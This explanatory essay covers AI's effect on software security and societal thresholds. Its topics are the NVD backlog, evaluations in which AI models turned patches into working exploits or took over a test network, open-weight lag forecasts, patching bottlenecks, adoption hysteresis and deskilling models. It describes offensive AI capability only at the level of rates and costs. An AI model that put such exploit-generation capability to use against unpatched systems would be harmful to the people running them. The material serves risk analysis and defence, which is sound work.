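Submissions to NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). Most of that rise came before AI could find flaws on a large scale, so AI is adding to an overload that already existed. In April 2026 NIST decided to analyse only the most critical entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it also stopped analysing entries from before March. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist,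 said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" and that the backlog was still growing. NIST, like Clarkesworld and curl, chose to accept less work. About 2,100 new CVEs have appeared each week this year, and companies must now judge most of the less critical ones without NIST's help.

The people who fix software also have less time to do it. A patch reveals where the flaw was, so publishing it endangers everyone who has not yet installed it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested how quickly AI could turn patches into exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The AI model Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches, the first within an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. It also produced exploits for 8 of 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. The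 publicly available Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. In a study of Firefox patches, users received them a median of 19 days after the fixes became public in the source code. Windows patches take about seven days to reach 90% of devices under Microsoft's managed update service, which doesn't force a restart until day 11.

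An attacker could do less with one exploit than the results suggest. The Firefox tests used a single component outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits help only someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker must also find targets and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to be the slowest step, and that delay gave defenders much of their time to install patches.

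### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for flaws, so it is unclear who gains when searching gets cheaper. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's simple models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) suggest that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first, but defenders gain once investment is high enough.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that attackers find a share a of all the flaws in a program, that defenders independently find a share d, and that defenders fix a share f of what they find. The share that attackers can use is

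usable flaws = a × (1 − f × d)

If both sides search equally well, a equals d, and the results are:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix 80% | Usable if they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% | 25% | 80% |
| 99% | 1% | 21% | 87% |

When defenders fix every flaw they find, the share of flaws attackers can use rises to 25% and then falls almost to zero as both sides search more thoroughly, because defenders miss fewer flaws. This benefit shrinks as f, the fraction of found flaws that defenders fix, falls. When f is one half or less, the usable share keeps rising as both sides search more. The 12% in the last column is the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that maintainers had patched by November. That share may rise as they work through recent reports, and they probably fix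 the most dangerous flaws first, so real attackers should do less well than the column suggests.

The argument also assumes that the number of flaws is limited. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, describes an optimistic scenario in which there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" that people can find and fix, and a pessimistic one in which each new model discovers kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. In the pessimistic scenario, defenders would have to return to the low end of the table with every release. New software keeps adding flaws in either case.

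### Using AI to fix flaws faster

Defenders therefore need AI to help them check and patch flaws as well as find them, and there is some evidence that it can. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two releases earlier with Opus 4.6. Companies using Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches and check code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

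Claude Security's users, mostly organisations whose paid staff repair their own code, patched about 700 flaws a week, around 30 times as many as open-source maintainers patched for Anthropic. The flaws may also differ between the two groups, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to open source's reliance on volunteers, who have to work through a formal reporting process.

Red Hat and its parent company IBM are trying to use paid staff to fix open-source software. Their Lightwell project has a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the project fixed more than 400 flaws between June and October. That is about 100 a month, a slow start for a project of that size, although each fix must work in older versions that customers still run.

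AI companies have mainly contributed money and computing. Seven of them helped fund $12.5 million in grants in March to help maintainers handle the influx, according to the Atlantic Council. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund in the form of credits for using Claude, SecurityWeek reports. The fund is meant to support patching widely used projects, automating that work, and developing designs that prevent whole classes of attack (TNW, 2026). Such designs could help most in the long run because they reduce the number of new flaws, not just the time each one takes. However, the credits do not directly pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing the results.

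### Work that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law applies to repairs as well as to AI research. Suppose a repair takes ten hours, six to understand the flaw and write the patch and four to review, test and release it. If AI did the first six hours of work instantly, the same people could still make only 2.5 times as many repairs. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they now find flaws more than ten times as fast, so they would still fall behind unless they had started with a lot of spare capacity.

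At curl, some of the patches Anthropic's scanner proposed were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Claude Security likewise requires a person to approve each change. That person has to be someone the project trusts, and such people are scarce. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Higgins interviews Phil Estes, an Amazon Web Services engineer, who considers working with the existing project the tricky last step, even for someone who brings a tested fix.

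A fix in a project's current code may not reach all its users, because many run older versions. Someone must adapt the fix to each older version, which programmers call backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher, describes looking for fixes that are in the main code but missing from released versions. This search used to be very hard and is now easy, for attackers as well as defenders.

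After a patch is released, owners still have to install it. Companies test patches first because a faulty one can stop their business, and factories and hospitals may allow changes only during fixed maintenance periods. Some devices no longer get updates from their manufacturers, and others have owners who never check for them, like many of the cheap television boxes in Anthropic's copying tests. Writing patches faster doesn't help these devices, but owners can disconnect them, replace them or limit their network access.

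### How early a queue shows overload

The earliest sign of an overload is that reports arrive faster than the team closes them. Suppose a team can handle 100 reports a week, and the number it receives rises from 90 to 110. Its backlog now grows by 10 a week, but chance typically moves it by about 14 a week in either direction, so a few weeks of growth is weak evidence of an overload. After eight weeks the backlog has grown by about 80, roughly twice the change that chance would typically produce, though a new report still waits less than a week.

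A backlog's growth is more informative than its size. A backlog of 80 is normal for a team that receives 99 reports a week, but about nine times the usual number for one that receives 90. Teams that track arrivals can see trouble even sooner, as arrivals approach capacity, provided they know their real capacity. Volunteers often don't, because their free time changes from month to month.

The larger the overload, the less time the sign leaves to respond. By convention, people who find flaws publish them 90 days after discovery even if no patch exists, so a 90-day wait is a threshold. Waits reach 90 days after about two and a half years at 110 reports a week, but after only about 90 days at 200 a week. The larger overload is obvious within a week or two, but the agency in the invented timetable, which needed 79 days to respond, would have almost no time to spare.

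The average waiting time rises much later, because a team knows how long a report took only after closing it. In the example with 110 arrivals, the reports the team closes in week eight have waited about five days. But the average over the past year has risen only from 17 hours to about a day, because most of the reports it covers came before the overload.

The average time to close a report may never rise if the team handles the newest or easiest reports first. The team could promptly close 100 of the 110 reports that arrive each week and leave ten untouched. The average, which covers only closed reports, would stay low while the backlog grew to 520 in a year. Either the number of open reports or the age of the oldest ones would reveal the problem.

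Anthropic's May update said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, a figure that presumably covers only the 75 flaws maintainers had already patched. If all 530 reported flaws had taken two weeks, and Anthropic had reported them at a steady rate since the April launch, about 165 would still have been open on 22 May, rather than the actual 455.

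## Releases and habits that cannot be undone

A software team that falls a year behind on its reports can still catch up, however slowly, by adding capacity. But some changes persist after their cause is gone. This is called hysteresis, and a small model of adoption shows how it arises.

Suppose that many identical firms can buy the same AI system. Each gains a from the system itself, plus b times x, where x is the share of firms that already use it, because the system is more useful when customers and suppliers have it too. Running it costs c. A firm uses the system if

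a + b · x > c

When no firm uses the system, x is 0, so firms start once a exceeds c. When every firm uses it, x is 1, and they stop only once a + b falls below c. If c is $10,000 a month and b is $4,000, firms start when a passes $10,000 but don't stop until it falls below $6,000.

| Value of a | If nobody uses the system yet | If every firm already does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody starts | Everyone stops |
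| 7 | Nobody starts | Everyone continues |
| 9 | Nobody starts | Everyone continues |
| 11 | Everyone starts | Everyone continues |

When a is between 6 and 10, the outcome depends on how many firms already use the system. At a = 8, the gain equals the cost when half the firms use it. If more than half do, the rest join, and if fewer do, the users give it up. The distance between the two thresholds is b, so a technology whose value doesn't depend on other users has only one threshold.

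The gap also means that a tax large enough to prevent adoption may be too small to reverse it. Suppose a has reached 10.5 and a government wants a tax that will keep firms from using the system. A tax of 0.5 is enough before any firm starts, but after every firm has started, the tax must exceed 4.5, nine times as much.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no lower threshold. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publication permanently removes these options, because anyone can copy the files, strip out the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. Self-copying programs persist for the same reason.

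The harm from a release can still fade. Defenders may fix the flaws the model can find, and criminals may move on to better models. But these changes depend on other people, and the developer can do little to speed them up.

The strongest models are closed, and open-weight models reach the same scores some months later. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. But 8 points is almost seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured. The lag in months depends on which closed model one picks as the match.

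In July, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On single tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it matched closed models released almost seven months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI warned that the result applies only to hacking and does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

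Other estimates for hacking are similar. The firm Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. For general ability, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, on 3 December, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

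All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot see in advance, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The figures could also be too high, because the outside services that researchers use to run open models sometimes run them badly.

### From a lag to a date

The date a closed model first shows an ability, plus the lag between closed and open models, gives a forecast of when anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability. Once that model is released, nobody can take it back.

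| Ability | A closed model showed it | 93 days later | Four months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building complete software exploits (Claude Mythos Preview) | 7 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| Taking over AISI's hardest test network (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1 December 2026 | 4 March 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

For the first ability, the forecast was about right. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that open models with skills like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a test of flaws in Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily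 be due to chance.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a separate experiment supports it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

The second forecast is less certain. GPT-6 Astra also took over the network, and it was already public by early November, so all the dates in that row may be at least three weeks too late. If the private benchmarks are right and the lag is nearly twice as long, the last date moves into early 2028. A developer also has to decide to publish the weights. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service.

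AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to closed models to prepare before others have the same abilities without the same safeguards. The agency in the invented timetable needed 79 days, so with a 93-day lag it would finish 14 days early. Repairing software takes much longer. At the pace they have handled Anthropic's reports, maintainers would complete about 400 patches in four months, less than a tenth of what was outstanding in November.

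Large open models need expensive hardware, so it also matters when a home computer can run an equally capable model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year. At that pace, anyone with a good graphics card could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

### The case for publishing

Open weights have real benefits. AISI notes that users can run such models privately, adapt them, pay only for computing, and rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights.

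Defenders also argue for open models. Hugging Face relied on one, GLM-5.2, during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini say an open model protects their security company, Hacktron, from export controls and from hidden restrictions that could make a closed model worse at security work.

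The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot.

Papadatos's point is strong for the months just after release, when few owners have installed patches. It is weaker as an argument for keeping weights closed permanently, because hospitals and small companies also need tools that no supplier can switch off. Developers could get much of the benefit at less risk by first giving defenders time with a closed version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and publishing the weights later. But this works only if the closed version helps defenders in an emergency, and the leading closed models did not help Hugging Face. Official review is also weakest for open models, where a mistake is hardest to correct.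 The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

### Two models of lost skill

People can also become dependent on AI gradually, by no longer practising what it does for them. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this with two variables between 0 and 1. H is people's skill, and D is the share of their work they hand over to AI. The AI's capability, K, is fixed.

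change in H = α · (H + ε) · (1 − H) · (1 − D) − β · H · D

change in D = γ · (K − H) · D · (1 − D) + δ · D² · (1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn only from the work they still do, learn faster if they already have some skill, and forget in proportion to how much work they hand over. The term ε, set at 0.01, lets somebody with no skill begin to learn. In the second equation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are and when others do the same. This social effect, δ, works like b in the adoption model.

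Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with 50 runs at each of 50 values of K:

| AI capability (K) | Average skill people keep |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the simulation, skill falls fastest near K = 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings. Under the equations alone, a fully skilled population that hands over nothing stays stable until K reaches 1. Random variation in the simulation pushes people into dependence earlier.

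To place real models on this scale, Park and colleagues divided each model's score by an expert's on four tests and averaged the results. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57, GPT-4 scored 0.86 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96. By this measure AI crossed the critical level in March 2023, three years before the paper appeared, so the level is no use as an advance warning. Park and colleagues treat these scores as upper limits, since benchmarks can overstate real competence. Revising just one disputed bar exam result would lower GPT-4's score to 0.83.

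Hysteresis is severe in this model. Once people have almost no skill and hand over everything, even a poor AI is better than they are, so reducing K from 0.95 to 0.5 changes nothing. If they lost AI altogether (D = 0), they would stop forgetting, and recovery would be slow but certain. By the first equation, skill would rise from 0 to one half in about 4.6 / α, or from 0.1 to one half in about 2.1 / α. The paper's claim that a society might need centuries therefore depends on how fast a whole society relearns, which nobody has measured directly.

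Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about withdrawal. The skill in this model, z, is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it by exploring, which means diagnosing, testing and revising for themselves. With Battu's example numbers,

change in z = 4 · s · z² · (1 − z) − (1 − s) · z

where s is the amount of exploring, equal to 0.85 − 0.6u, and u is the intensity of AI use from 0 to 1. Because of the square, weak skills rebuild very slowly. Someone with a tenth of the full skill gains from exploring only about a fifth as fast as someone with a quarter. Below a minimum level, forgetting outpaces rebuilding and the skill disappears:

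| AI use (u) | Skill that people can sustain | Minimum skill for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Above 0.583 | None | No level is enough |

Suppose heavy AI use lowers people's skill and they then stop using AI. Their skill recovers if it is still above 0.05. If they only cut their use to 0.5, their skill must still be above 0.29 to recover.

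The time available depends on how far past the threshold they went. One unit of time here is how long a completely unpractised skill takes to fall by 63%. At full AI use, skill drops from 0.95 to 0.29 after 2.2 units and to 0.05 after 5.1. At u = 0.6, just past the threshold, skill takes about 32 units to reach 0.05. For half of that time it is between 0.6 and 0.4, and anyone tracking it then might think the decline had almost stopped.

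Battu calls these numbers illustrative and has not fitted them to data. The minimum level exists only if weak skills rebuild disproportionately slowly. If the exponent on z were below 1 instead of 2, skill would recover smoothly. The two models give different results for complete withdrawal because Battu assumes that routine work wears skills down even without AI, whereas Park and colleagues assume that people who do all their own work forget nothing.

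In Battu's model, an AI system can increase exploration and make skills more secure by asking for the user's own diagnosis first or by offering competing hypotheses.

### What researchers have measured

Park and colleagues summarise several field studies in which people lost skills they had handed over to automation. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 for only four 90-minute sessions later scored 17% lower than others on exams without it. Nineteen experienced doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel found 21% fewer when they worked without it. In an older study of aircraft automation, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator, although their manual flying skills held up well.

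These studies show that skills decline, but they don't show that skills collapse past a threshold. Park and colleagues used one measurement from each study to set one forgetting rate, so the model was certain to fit. They also made some rough conversions, treating the 38% of pilots who failed as a 38% loss of average skill and turning a correlation between satellite navigation use and poorer spatial memory into a 30% decline over three years.

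The best test used 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model explained about 95% of the variation with three adjustable numbers. Two rival models with 16 and 30 adjustable numbers fitted slightly better. However, the model's input was internet use, not AI, and other changes in schools could have lowered scores in the same countries. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish the cause, and they describe the critical level as a hypothesis that follows from their equations, not an observed fact.

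Evidence about recovery is even thinner. Exam scores did not fall among the students whose AI gave hints instead of answers. Park and colleagues cite this group as preliminary support for their account of recovery, but these students never lost the skill, so their results are evidence about prevention rather than recovery.

Battu proposes a direct test in which researchers would bring several teams to the same level of AI use by different routes, some through a period of heavy use, and then give them all unfamiliar problems. The results would support the model if the teams with a history of heavy use did worse and retraining closed the gap. There would be no hysteresis if performance depended only on current use.

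### The value of acting early

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that risks from which humanity could never recover call for prevention, because nobody could learn from the failure afterwards. Similar reasoning applies to smaller steps that cannot be undone.

Suppose a model brings benefits worth 1 a month for 24 months but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does harm worth 5 a month. The developer can release it now or first spend three months on tests that would certainly reveal the danger. The average result is:

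| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the model after three months of harm | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Nobody can withdraw it | 12 | 18.9 |

Delaying a release for tests does more harm than good if the developer can withdraw the model later, but the same tests are clearly worthwhile if nobody can. In that second case, even tests that caught only half of the dangerous models would raise the result from 12 to about 14.7.

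Irreversibility matters even when a threshold is crossed slowly and visibly, because milder responses stop working before more drastic ones do. In Battu's example at full AI use, halving that use saves the skill only if it happens within the first 2.2 units of time, and stopping completely works only within the first 5.1. After that, only retraining that lifts skill above the minimum, or a change in how people work, can bring it back.

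The agency in the first timetable acted 22 days late, but its measure could still bring the effect back down. An equally late response to lost skills might not reverse the loss.

People also notice the loss of a skill only if they look for it. Battu's model predicts that people will keep doing familiar tasks well, and perhaps faster than before, but become worse at handling new ones. An employer who tracked only output would see an improvement, while regular tests without AI would show the decline. America's aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often.

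In Park and colleagues' simulation at K = 0.9, doing a fifth of the work without AI nearly doubled the skill people kept, from 0.16 to 0.31. That was still a heavy loss, and people kept more than half their skill only when they did two-fifths of the work without AI. An employer who requires that much practice loses some output but can drop the rule if studies show that skills recover on their own. If the employer waits for the studies instead, workers may lose skills that turn out not to recover.

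## How differences among targets and adopters spread a threshold out

The firms in the adoption model were identical, so they all started using the AI system at once and all stopped at once. Real firms gain different amounts from AI, and targets differ in how well they protect themselves and how much a thief could take. These differences usually turn a jump into a gradual change, but they can also create a jump.

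### Adding up many steps

Take again the 1,000 companies that each become vulnerable to an attack at their own level of AI capability. If their thresholds follow a bell curve, the standard deviation s measures the spread, and about two-thirds of them lie within s of the average. Each company also has a short transition of its own, with the w of the S-shaped formula. The two combine as

transition width ≈ 2.56 · √(s² + 3.3w²)

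If w is 0.2 index points and capability grows by 14 points a year, the spread between companies soon matters far more than the suddenness of each one:

| Spread of thresholds (s) | Growth needed, 10% to 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical companies) | 0.9 points | 23 days |
| 1 point | 2.7 points | 10 weeks |
| 5 points | 12.8 points | 11 months |

Differences among the companies also reduce the effect of a new release. A five-point rise, like the one Claude Fable 5.2 brought, exposes at most 38% of the companies if s is 5, compared with 84% in the earlier example with w = 1.

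Attacks on the most vulnerable companies also provide a warning. With s = 5, the weakest of the 1,000 becomes exposed about 16 points, or 14 months at the current pace, before the average one. That is far longer than the 79 days the agency in the invented timetable needed, but the warning helps only if somebody notices the first victims and recognises that others will follow.

### Targets worth different amounts

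For a thief, the important difference is value. Suppose that the number of targets worth more than v dollars is

number of targets = A / v

where A is a constant, so half as many targets are worth more than $200 as are worth more than $100. An attack with a 1% chance of success pays if the target is worth more than 100 times the cost of an attempt. When the cost falls from $1.05 to 95 cents, the break-even value therefore falls from $105 to $95. If 10,000 targets are worth more than $105, about 11,050 are worth more than $95, a rise of 11%. With 10,000 identical targets worth $100 each, the same price cut took the number worth attacking from none to all of them.

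If the number of targets falls as 1/v^α instead, the exponent α measures how alike they are. A higher α means that values are closer together:

| α | Targets worth attacking at 95 cents, for every 100 at $1.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 122 |
| 5 | 165 |
| 20 | 740 |

The price cut adds only the least valuable targets, so if α is 1 and the largest target is worth $1 million, it raises the number of targets by 11% but their total value by only about 1%. The cryptocurrency thefts of 2026 followed this pattern.

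The effect can be large even without a threshold. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI cut the cost of a targeted phishing email about twentyfold. If α is 1, that makes about twenty times as many people worth targeting. The number of worthwhile targets grows smoothly as the cost falls, but if one new product brings the whole reduction at once, victims still see a sudden rise in attacks.

Nobody knows α for most crimes. In Xiao and colleagues' test on smart contracts, two contracts held 92% of the money the agents could have taken, which suggests a very uneven distribution. Standard products can make targets more alike, for example when millions of people have accounts with the same payment limit.

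### How American firms have adopted AI

Adoption by firms is the best-measured example of many separate thresholds. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reprints the recent results for all firms with employees, shown here with the earlier ones:

| Question | Period | Firms saying yes |
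|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| | September 2025 | about 10% |
| AI in any business function | 3–16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| | 20 April–3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| | 21 September–4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 5–18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| | 19 October–1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The Census Bureau has changed its survey wording twice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the Bureau decided in November 2025 to ask about all business functions, so the apparent jump from 10% to 17% is not a jump in adoption. The second change followed an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The share of firms that didn't know whether they used it then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know'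 Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has shown that the new name was the reason.

Under each wording of the question, the share of firms using AI rose gradually. When the question asked about any business function, the share never rose by more than 1.1 percentage points between one survey and the next, although developers released several much stronger models in those months. If adoption follows the S-shaped formula, the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks implies that it takes almost nine years to go from 10% to 90%. The rise on the old question between 2023 and 2025 gives nearly the same estimate. Both estimates extrapolate from the lower quarter of the curve and assume that every firm will eventually use AI, so they could easily be wrong by several years.

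Firms can also predict fairly well when they will adopt AI. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' plans with their actual use six months later. In late 2023, firms expected much faster growth in AI use than they achieved. But in the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

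Large firms are generally more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison's averages over six surveys put adoption in October 2026 at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 21.1% among those with five to nine, and 23.3% among those with one to four. Adoption also varies by industry. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI when 18% of all firms did.

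These surveys count a firm as soon as it uses AI at all, but a firm must cross further thresholds before AI changes how it works. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Among graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, 86% use AI but only 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

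Spending is the most uneven measure. Ramp, which handles payments for more than 85,000 American businesses, found that the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1% was $10,200, Inc. Russia reports. Ramp's customers are more likely than other firms to use digital tools, so the median for all American firms may be lower.

### Does slow adoption slow everything else?

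Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption limits how quickly AI can affect the world. Somebody must first turn a better model into a useful product, and then people and organisations must change how they work, which happens no faster than people can adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers demand proof that a system is safe.

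Most business surveys so far support the view that AI's economic effects arrive gradually. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

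The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI quickly, even in fields such as medicine. Some people start using AI at work before their employers adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, more than double the share of firms using AI. But Allen attributes most of such gaps to sampling, because surveys of workers reach more people from large firms. The gap is therefore weak evidence that workers are ahead of their employers.

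A stronger reply is that some effects need very few adopters. Ramp's chief economist estimates that, among the businesses in its data, about 1% account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. AI research is an extreme case, because a handful of developers could speed it up with their own models while three-quarters of firms used no AI. Crime is another, because thieves don't need regulators' approval and their victims don't have to adopt anything.

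Better AI may also make adoption easier, for example by connecting to a company's old software without a specialist's help. It would not remove legal liability or a hospital's need to test a new system, so it would ease adoption more in some industries than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore convincing about the wider economy over the next few years, but it is little reassurance where a few users can cause the effect.

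### When differences create a jump

Adding up the steps of many targets or adopters gives a smooth curve only if each acts independently. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a case where people respond to each other. Each of 100 people in a square joins a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, another needs one rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody breaks a window, the person who needs one rioter joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

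Now suppose that the person who would have joined after one person rioted will join only after two have. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins. An observer who knew only the average willingness to riot could not have told the two crowds apart.

More variety can even cause the jump. Suppose people's thresholds for joining a riot follow a bell curve with an average of 25 rioters. The riot stops at about six people if the standard deviation is 12.2, but everyone joins if it is 12.3, because the crowd has slightly more people who are easily drawn in.

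The same calculation shows when differences between firms are large enough to prevent a jump in adoption. Keep the earlier model's running cost of $10,000 a month and its extra gain b of up to $4,000 from other users, but let a, the gain from the system itself, vary between firms along a bell curve with standard deviation s:

| Spread in gains (s) | Adoption jumps up when the average gain passes | Adoption collapses when the average gain falls below | Share of firms before and after the upward jump |
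|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $6,000 | 0% and 100% |
| $400 | $9,140 | $6,860 | 5% and 100% |
| $800 | $8,580 | $7,420 | 12% and 100% |
| $1,500 | $8,020 | $7,980 | 36% and 76% |
| $1,600 or more | no jump | no collapse | – |

When another 1% of firms adopt, the gain from adopting rises by 1% of b for everyone else, which brings in at most 0.4 × b / s per cent more firms. If 0.4 × b / s is below 1, each wave of adopters brings in a smaller one, like a worm with a reproduction number below 1, and adoption is smooth and easy to reverse. Differences among firms therefore have to be large compared with firms' influence on each other to spread the threshold out.

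The table also shows why a gradual rise in adoption is weak evidence that it will stay gradual. With s = $1,500, adoption rises smoothly to 36% and then jumps to 76%. Adoption among American firms is about 25%, and nobody has measured how much it depends on adoption by their customers and rivals. The steady rise so far fits models with a late jump as well as it fits models without one.

### Uneven networks

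Differences in how many connections people or machines have can remove a threshold altogether. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied this in 2001, partly to explain why some computer viruses survived for a long time while infecting very few machines. Let λ be the average number of infections that an infected machine would pass along one connection before someone cleans it, and let k be a machine's number of connections. An infection can persist if

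λ > (average of k) / (average of k²)

If every machine has ten connections, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. If instead 1% of machines have 505 connections and the rest have five, the average is still ten, but the average of k² is 2,575, so the threshold falls to about 0.004. An infection that follows connections at random usually reaches the best-connected machines early, and each of those can then infect hundreds of others.

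In some large networks, a few machines have so many connections that the average of k² grows without limit as the network grows. The threshold then shrinks towards zero, so any infection can persist, however weakly it spreads. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the share of infected machines at low λ in one such network is about

2 · exp(−1 / (mλ))

where m is the smallest number of connections any machine has. With m = 3 and λ = 0.05, about a quarter of one per cent of machines stay infected. In a network with the same average number of connections spread evenly, the infection would die out, because the threshold there is about 0.17.

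In a real network, the number of connections a machine can have is limited, so the threshold is very low but not zero. An outbreak just above the threshold is tiny, which makes it hard to notice, but defenders who do notice it have time to respond. Patching machines at random helps little in such a network, but in the example, protecting the 1% of machines with 505 connections would raise the threshold from 0.004 to at least 0.2.

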